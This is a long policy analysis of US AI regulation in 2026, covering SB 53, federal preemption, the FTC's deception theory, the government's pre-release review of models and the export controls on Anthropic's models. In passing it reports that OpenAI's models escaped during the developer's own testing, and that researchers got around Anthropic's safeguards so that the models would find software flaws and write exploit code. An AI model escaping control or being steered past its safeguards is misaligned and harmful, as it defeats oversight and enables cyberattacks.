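In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". In his view, the law requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and keep to it.

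Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. That isn't very surprising for a law less than a year old, and New York and Colorado can't enforce theirs until January. State officials have mostly used their older powers instead. A coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. So few states have a frontier-model law that most of the 15 can't have had one.

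### The complaint about fifty sets of rules

Companies and the Trump administration say the states are creating a patchwork of laws that no business can follow. In his executive order of December 2025, the president warned of "50 discordant" state standards, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Some companies have gone to court. Musk's xAI sued to block California's law on disclosing training data and Colorado's 2024 act, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*.

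The complaint is weak for frontier models. Few states have laws covering them, the two main laws share their definitions, and the full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the New York law "closely tracks" California's. The differences add paperwork, but a company can usually satisfy both laws by following the stricter one. For example, a company that sends New York an incident report within 72 hours can send it to California the same day.

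Businesses have a better case on automated decisions, where the rules apply to ordinary employers, landlords and lenders. A company that operates in both Colorado and California has to work out which of its systems are covered under two different definitions. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have also told Colorado's attorney general that the draft rules may conflict with existing laws.

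Timing is another problem. The US Chamber of Commerce complained in October that Colorado would publish its final rules only shortly before companies had to obey them. Its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw fairly objected that this promise wasn't binding. The EU faced a similar problem when its technical standards were late, and it postponed its high-risk rules by law.

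The states reply that people need protection now and that their laws are moderate. Senator James Coleman, a sponsor of the Colorado law, said the law protects residents while "fostering a vibrant business environment", according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Hochul's decision to copy California's definitions is a more convincing answer because it shows that states can reduce the differences between their laws without being told to.

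California's legislators also applied the patchwork argument to their own cities, which SB 53 bars from adding rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets incident-reporting standards at least as strict as SB 53's, the state can let developers follow those instead. New York's law has the same provision but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

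## Whether federal law could override the states

Congress could cancel most state AI laws with a single statute, so whether guardrails are coming "anyway", as the journalists claim, depends on Congress. President Trump and Republican leaders have been trying to stop state AI laws since the spring of 2025 but have failed so far, mainly because they lacked the votes. The bills that came closest to agreement in 2026 would have replaced state duties on AI developers with federal ones.

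### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airline fares, routes and services. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication if a company cannot obey both, if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

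A federal standard can be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states can require employers to pay more. The airline law is a very low ceiling, because it barred states from regulating fares and phased out federal control of them too. Much of the argument about AI is over which kind Congress should set.

A federal agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1986 when it held that the Federal Communications Commission could not dictate how states calculated telephone companies' costs for local calls. An executive order is weaker still because it is the president's instruction to federal officials. Trump can order the Justice Department to sue California over SB 53, the state's frontier-model law, but he cannot make the law unenforceable by executive order.

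Older federal statutes already preempt some state rules on AI. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Chatbot companies can rely less on Section 230.

### The moratorium of 2025

Republicans first tried to stop the states through the tax and spending bill of 2025. In May, the House voted 215 to 214 for a version that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models or automated decisions. It exempted criminal laws and general laws that apply to AI as they do to any other technology, but had no exemption for child safety and no federal rules to replace the state ones. If it had become law, SB 53 and the laws on companion chatbots would have been largely unenforceable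 from the start.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money, because the procedure Republicans were using allows only budget measures. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which might have undone the exemption. Blackburn dropped the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

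The vote count overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the deal collapsed. But the moratorium failed even though it was in a bill that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes, and 17 Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it. House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and gave up in early December.

### The executive order of December 2025

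Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to the text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general would set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
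- States with laws on that list would lose some of their remaining money from a federal broadband programme, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The FCC would consider a national reporting standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, would explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws.

Several of these measures depend on the Commerce Department's list. The broadband condition applies to the states on it, and the FCC's deadline is counted from the day the list is published. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported in late April that the list had been due by 11 March. That wording suggests the department had missed the date.

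The broadband condition is also narrow. It covers only "non-deployment funds", meaning money for purposes other than building the networks, and only as far as federal law allows. Agencies cannot add whatever conditions they like to grants Congress created, so a state that lost money could sue to get it back.

The order's exemptions for state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI apply only to the bill that the White House was to propose to Congress. They do not limit the litigation task force, which could challenge a child-safety law that the attorney general considered unlawful.

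ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, even though the president had warned them not to six months earlier.

### The state laws in court

Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order singled out. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later. It argued that the law denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between races or sexes while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not argue preemption in its announcement, probably because Congress had passed no AI law that Colorado's could conflict with.

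Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May, state legislators replaced the law with a milder one. The bill passed the state House 57 to 6, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but business groups had also wanted the change.

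The task force's instructions also mention the argument that state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce in other states. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling seems to weaken that argument against SB 53, even though the law's effects reach well beyond California. The Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. California had applied the same rule to its own farmers, and SB 53 likewise gives no advantage to Californian companies.

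xAI lost an early round in Minnesota, which bans technology that makes realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. The law allows penalties of $500,000 per violation and took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued five days before that, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The main reasons, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day.

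The Minnesota ruling barely addresses preemption, which xAI did not raise, and it doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional. Companies may do better in later cases, because the First Amendment limits the states regardless of what Congress does. Laws that make developers publish information can also be challenged on First Amendment grounds, and Trump, in his order, asked the Commerce Department to look for such laws.

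### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its proposal in July 2026, almost four months late. It relies on a ban on deceptive business practices that Congress passed long before AI chatbots existed. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency believes consumers expect an AI system to pursue accuracy and the goals they give it. A company that secretly steers the system towards another goal may therefore be deceiving them. The FTC argues that if a state law requires the company to do this, it conflicts with the federal ban, which overrides it.

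Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It worries about being held responsible under Colorado's law if an employer uses the rankings to discriminate, so it adjusts the rankings without telling the employer. Under the FTC's theory, the adjustment deceives the employer, and Colorado's law is no defence.

The argument is weak because it assumes the company adjusts the rankings "secretly". The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling customers clearly what its system is designed to do. The software company can therefore obey both laws by adjusting the rankings and saying so. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC might answer with the obstacle argument and claim that Colorado's law pushes companies towards changes that are hard to disclose fully. That claim is more defensible, but to accept it, a court would have to strike down a state law because of what some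 companies might do in response to it.

The FTC's authority is also in doubt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in a comment opposing the proposal that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place (EFF, 2026). A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and judges don't have to accept that reading. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC statement on AI bias lacks conviction* pointed out that even Colorado's original law did not expressly require anyone to build ideological bias into a model.

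The public could comment on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until 31 July. There was no sign of a final version by early December. Even if the FTC adopts the statement and the courts accept its theory, it would hardly affect SB 53, because publishing a safety framework doesn't change a model's answers.

### Federal bills that would replace state rules

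The administration also asked Congress for a law. In March 2026 it published a proposal that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls a "comprehensive national legislative framework". Trump's order had required a proposal that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres, and state governments' purchase and use of AI. Chatbot rules for minors would probably have survived on these terms. New York's duty to respond to suicidal thoughts is less certain to have survived, because it also covers adults. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

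On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

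The audits would go beyond SB 53, which requires none. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, so a later administration could not simply close them. But other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

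Senators Cruz, John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, then negotiated a stronger bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would give developers of the most capable models a *duty of care*, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

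The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but the senators had not published the text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones. Even so, its rules for frontier models would have been stricter than any current state law, and the power to block a model before release would arguably go further than the EU's AI Act.

The table shows how each proposal would have affected the main kinds of state rules. The entries for the House draft are inferred from its ban on laws that target development.

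| State rule | Moratorium passed by the House, 2025 | House draft, June 2026 | Senate talks, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model safety laws | Blocked for ten years, with no replacement | Blocked for three years; federal risk duties and audits instead | Overridden; duty of care and power to block a release instead |
| Companion-chatbot laws | Mostly blocked | Probably kept where they regulate use | Unclear |
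| Colorado's rules on automated decisions | Blocked | Probably kept | Unclear |
| General consumer-protection and liability law | Kept | Probably kept | Unclear |

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that by 11 September senators disagreed about how far the bill should go and who should run the safety tests, although it was still the AI bill most likely to pass that year. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on the bill, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By early December, there was no sign that Congress had passed either proposal.

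### Whether lawsuits would survive

A federal law could also affect the lawsuits that Virkkunen had in mind. Even the 2025 moratorium would have left general laws in place, so families could still have sued over deaths and states over deception. But a broader clause might stop some of those suits, because a court that awards damages for a badly designed product in effect sets a rule about its design.

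The Supreme Court has dealt with this problem in medicine. In 2008 it held that patients could not bring state-law claims over the safety of a medical device that federal regulators had approved through their strictest procedure. A year later it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label, although the same regulators had approved the label. The main difference was that Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but not for prescription drugs.

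If a bill lets the government clear AI models for release and also bars state "requirements" on those models, as the device law does, OpenAI could argue that claims about a cleared model's design are barred. The families' lawyers would want the bill to preserve those claims explicitly. Meta gave up the right to argue that federal law preempts its settlement on teenagers' accounts, but the AI companies have made no such promise in the chatbot cases.

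### One standard or fifty

The best argument for a single national law applies to frontier models, where the state with the strictest rule effectively decides for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The federal government also knows more about weapons and foreign cyberattacks than any state agency. Londono (2026) argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules. His commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, discusses Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI and points to other digital technologies, where he considers the regulatory patchwork costly and confusing.

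Trump's order also says rules that differ from state to state hurt start-ups most. This is plausible for hiring software but much less plausible for frontier models, because the main state duties do not apply to small developers.

The case for leaving states free to regulate AI rests largely on Congress's record. If Congress overrides state laws and then fails to update its own, nobody else can fill the gap. States can also correct mistakes faster, as Colorado did when it replaced its AI law before the law took effect. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for a "strong floor" of mandatory federal standards and independent audits that states could add to, and warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal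 ones.

Most of the coalition's demands would be compatible with a single standard for frontier models if it were strict enough and the government had the staff to enforce it. States would then gain little by running additional tests of their own. The case for preemption is much weaker for chatbots and hiring software, because companies can adapt those products to each state and Congress has offered little to replace the state rules on them.

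### Proposals for a ban, and the elections of November 2026

Some members of Congress want federal law to be much stricter than any state's. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people and any system with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the list of traits would cover systems people already use.

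In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. This ban is easier to defend because it targets a particular danger and would not affect most products. It would still be hard to draft, since developers already use AI to write much of their code, and legislators would have to specify how much human direction makes that acceptable.

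Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. After that, a bare moratorium on state AI laws, like the one proposed in 2025, is very unlikely to pass. But to enact their own law, Democrats will still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A ban on advanced AI is therefore unlikely before 2029, as are strict federal minimum standards that leave every state law in force.

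A bargain over preemption is still possible. Trahan and Klobuchar were willing to negotiate one in return for federal duties, and their party can ask for more after the elections. The administration has also become more interested in doing its own enforcement. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported on 6 November that the department was creating a group to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases.

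Republicans keep their majorities until the new members' terms begin on 3 January, and could try again to attach preemption to a year-end bill. If they fail, the state laws stay in force, and New York's frontier law and Colorado's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January.

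## How the US government reviews advanced models before release

Federal officials were already examining some AI models before release while senators argued over whether the government should be able to block unsafe ones. The officials do this under a framework that the White House calls voluntary, without a new statute. In June 2026 the administration also used its export powers against Anthropic, which shut down two new models worldwide as a result. These federal actions bypass the states and the courts, which Virkkunen stressed as routes to American guardrails.

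### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump opposed this kind of review when he began his second term, and in his first week he effectively ended President Biden's safety-testing requirements. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes his change of position to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced more agreements to test developers' models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

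On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that sets out a three-step review. First, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Finally, the developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure.

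Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer, though news reports usually describe the period as the last month before public release. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days, according to Mondaq.

Trump ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security argued that courts would immediately stop an attempt to impose one without plausible backing from Congress.

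The order is narrower than the AI Act, because the NSA's tests concern only cyber abilities. Officials may also look at other dangers, but they haven't published any commitment to do so. CAISI has its own testing agreements, yet the order gives its parent agency only a consulting role, so it's unclear how much the reviewers use CAISI's experience.

### What officials have kept secret

The administration finished the framework in early August and went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and there was no sign of it by early December.

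Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on people briefed at those meetings. They said the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Reviewers must keep a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single agency in charge. They have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

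Nobody outside the process knows what happens if officials object to a release. The order gives them no power to stop it and contains no procedure for settling a disagreement. The framework may contain such a procedure, but companies that weren't invited to the meetings can't check whether it does.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile governments would learn which abilities worry it most. But Trump's order already classifies the tests and the threshold for coverage. The order does not classify the framework itself, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted. An attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review takes or who makes the final decision.

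A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) objected in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules while most open-source developers have not. The secrecy puts smaller companies with closed models at a disadvantage because they can't tell whether the framework covers them. It matters less to open-source developers because the framework excludes their models.

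That exclusion is a more serious weakness than the secrecy. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights after the developer publishes them, so a review before release is the government's only chance to act. A review in the final weeks is also too late to prevent a model from escaping during the developer's own tests, as OpenAI's models did in July.

### Astra and GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced in early August that it was slowing the release of Astra because of the model's cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its own "critical" level for cyber risk. The company says models at this level need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

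Sam Altman confirmed at the G20 meeting that the administration had reviewed Astra, which OpenAI has since released. He called the review a "productive process" and pointed out that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He said in the same interview, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved. Neither OpenAI nor the administration has said how long officials had the model, what they found, or whether OpenAI changed anything because of the review.

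Slightly more is known about GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model that officials handled before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. One was the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose director, Michael Kratsios, ten weeks later urged the G20 not to write new AI rules. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

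OpenAI agreed, saying in a statement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and calling this a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks (The National, 2026). By 9 July it was moving ahead with the release. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not list them (Smillie, 2026).

If Altman is right, officials got a developer to change a frontier model before its public release. No American court is known to have done that, and SB 53 does not let California require such changes. But the evidence comes from the head of the company under review, who benefits from appearing responsible and on good terms with the government.

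### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which would let a user get the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models had them too.

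American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lutnick's letter therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a bank in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence by privately notifying a company if there is an unacceptable risk that exports will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce has often sent such "is-informed" letters to companies that export chips to China,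 according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*.

The letter to Anthropic went much further than these. Mayer Brown, a law firm, identified three novelties:

- Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology. Earlier proposals had dealt with its weights.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote access to software was not one, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress.
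- It required a licence for every foreign person in the world, although the regulation it cited is about military intelligence in particular countries.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The customer had a reasonable case, especially on remote access. But the government withdrew the controls within weeks, which probably left the court with little to decide. Commerce can therefore still use the same power on the next model.

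The restriction ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could provide the model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after they began. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

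Europeans lost access along with everyone else, but the letter also classed them as part of the risk. "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk," Virkkunen wrote (*EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, The Star, 2026). *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, warned that such restrictions could feed fears that outsiders can switch a critical technology "on and off". When Virkkunen told reporters in September that the two systems were similar, an American guardrail had recently cut off Europeans' access.

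### Why companies take part

A developer can legally refuse a review, and Fortune (2026) asked how the administration would enforce a voluntary process. The administration doesn't need to enforce it directly because it has other powers that companies don't want used against them.

Export control is the most obvious reason for a company to accept a review. A company that refused one and then released a model with strong cyber abilities could receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. Waiting up to 30 days harms a company much less than losing every foreign customer overnight, with no date for getting them back.

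The government is also a large customer. In February 2026 Anthropic turned down a Pentagon contract because the contract did not explicitly prohibit using Anthropic's technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that strike without human oversight. The administration said it was labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", a term for suppliers that the military considers unsafe to rely on. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Fortune (2026) reported. Although the dispute was not about testing models, it gave other developers reason to think that they could lose more than one contract if they refused the government.

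Mondaq noted that refusal could also damage a company's reputation. If a model later caused harm, the victims' lawyers could tell a jury that the company had turned down a voluntary government safety review, which may strengthen their liability case.

Critics on the right and left say the review process amounts to licensing. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, called the process an involuntary system of preapproval. In response to the August framework, the left-leaning Center for American Progress made nearly the same argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

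The GPT-5.6 case supports their view, since OpenAI held back a finished product at officials' request. The Anthropic episode is weaker evidence, because Lutnick used export law rather than the voluntary process, and Anthropic had already released the models. The process is also less orderly than licensing. American developers face some of the same pressure, but without the published criteria, reasons for refusal and right of appeal that a licensing authority normally provides.

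### The European plan

The Commission's published plan has separate projects for testing and access, but Axios presented the "blueprint" that Virkkunen mentioned in September as a single framework for both.

The European Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July, a week after Washington lifted its restrictions on Anthropic (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commission wants to fund a European capacity to evaluate models, which would support the AI Office and begin work in 2027. European officials now largely depend on developers' own results, which the new capacity would help them check.

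The Commission is writing the blueprint with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to help European authorities and companies get access to models that can find flaws in their software. Developers usually let only a few organisations use such models at first, and the Commission considers the selection opaque, according to Euronews (2026). The blueprint will also include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported.

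ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also supposed to build a secure platform for trying out AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026. Virkkunen said the plan would come with no new legislation, and The Record noted that it therefore has no legal force. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had completed the blueprint or that the platform was running.

The plan can't give Europe much influence over access because nearly all the models are American. A European hospital that follows the blueprint would still depend on a decision in Washington or San Francisco. The testing capacity is more promising, since it would help the AI Office use the access it can already demand.

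### Talks among the G7

The G7's leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. They discussed a scheme to give a limited number of trusted partners access to American frontier models, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). In a joint statement, they promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. But the G7 has no formal powers (B.T., 2026, *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*), so a promise of access depends on the United States keeping it.

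G7 digital ministers discussed the subject again in an online meeting on 20 October. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) summarised the French chair's statement in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The ministers discussed how developers could identify and reduce risks at every stage, including before release, and agreed that sharing information about dangers and incidents needs a coordinated approach. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate channels on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs.

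The group was only one option, and by early December the G7 did not appear to have created it. The ministers preferred to build on existing work, including a reporting scheme in which 31 organisations voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks. They did not agree on common tests or on recognising each other's results, either of which would spare developers much duplicate work.

The chair's statement contains some of the best official support for Virkkunen's argument. It describes several approaches within G7 jurisdictions as converging, and the United States took part in the meeting. However, a chair's statement is the host's summary, and this host is an EU member.

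The US government had meanwhile asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal makes joint testing easier, but the original request shows how much the administration can influence foreign safety tests without passing a rule.

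### How the two systems compare

| | US review before release | EU rules and action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None for the review; export controls are binding but separate | The AI Act is binding; the action plan is not |
| Who tests | Government officials, in addition to the developer | The developer and outside evaluators; EU capacity planned for 2027 |
| Models | Closed models above a secret threshold | Open and closed models above a published threshold, or designated by the Commission |
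| Dangers | Mainly cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation and threats to rights |
| Publicity | Framework and results unpublished | Rules published; developers' reports mostly private |
| If officials object | No published procedure; they have asked for a limited release | The AI Office can require a developer to reduce the risk and, as a last resort, restrict or withdraw the model |
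| Appeal | None in the order; export controls are hard to challenge | A hearing before any fine, then the EU's Court of Justice |

Trump's order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, which is probably why Anthropic's customer argued that Lutnick had no authority at all.

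The American government has nevertheless intervened faster and more forcefully than the EU. Lutnick's letter took two frontier models off the market three days after their launch, whereas the Commission has so far only mentioned a recall as a possibility. American officials also examine some models themselves before release, while the EU will not have its own testing capacity until at least 2027. The United States may well have had the more effective guardrail in 2026 against models that help people break into computers.

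The US review supports the cautious part of Virkkunen's claim, that the two sides have "very similar concerns". It also weakens the idea that guardrails are coming in spite of Washington, since the White House created this one. But the protections are less similar. American officials mainly protect national security, and they can treat foreign users as a threat, as they did in June. The AI Act also covers harms that a security agency might overlook, such as manipulation, and developers can't opt out of it as they can with the US review.

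The American review is also easy to abolish. A new president could end it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's testing requirements. To drop its own rules, the EU would have to amend a law, which requires a majority in Parliament and the agreement of most member governments.

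## Whether lawsuits after harm protect as well as rules in advance

The differences between Europe and the United States may be as small in practice as Virkkunen said for some harms but not for others. Lawsuits work fairly well when victims know what happened to them, can prove who did it, and are suing a company that can pay. They work badly when the harm is hidden or so large that it would bankrupt the company, and the worst fears about frontier models involve harms that large.

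### Shavell's four factors

The standard way to compare liability with regulation comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published in 1984, he identified four factors that decide which works better:

- *Knowledge of the risk.* If a company understands its risks better than the government does, it makes sense to let the company choose its own precautions and pay for any harm. If the government knows more, rules have the advantage.
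- *Ability to pay.* A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harms that would cost more than that. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".
- *The chance of escaping a suit.* Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each have lost too little to make suing worthwhile.
- *Administrative cost.* Courts cost money only after somebody is hurt, while taxpayers fund a regulator every year. But each lawsuit is expensive. In a later summary, *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell cites estimates that legal and related costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

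Shavell thought the law of his day fitted this analysis quite well, because it left ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulated major hazards to health and the environment.

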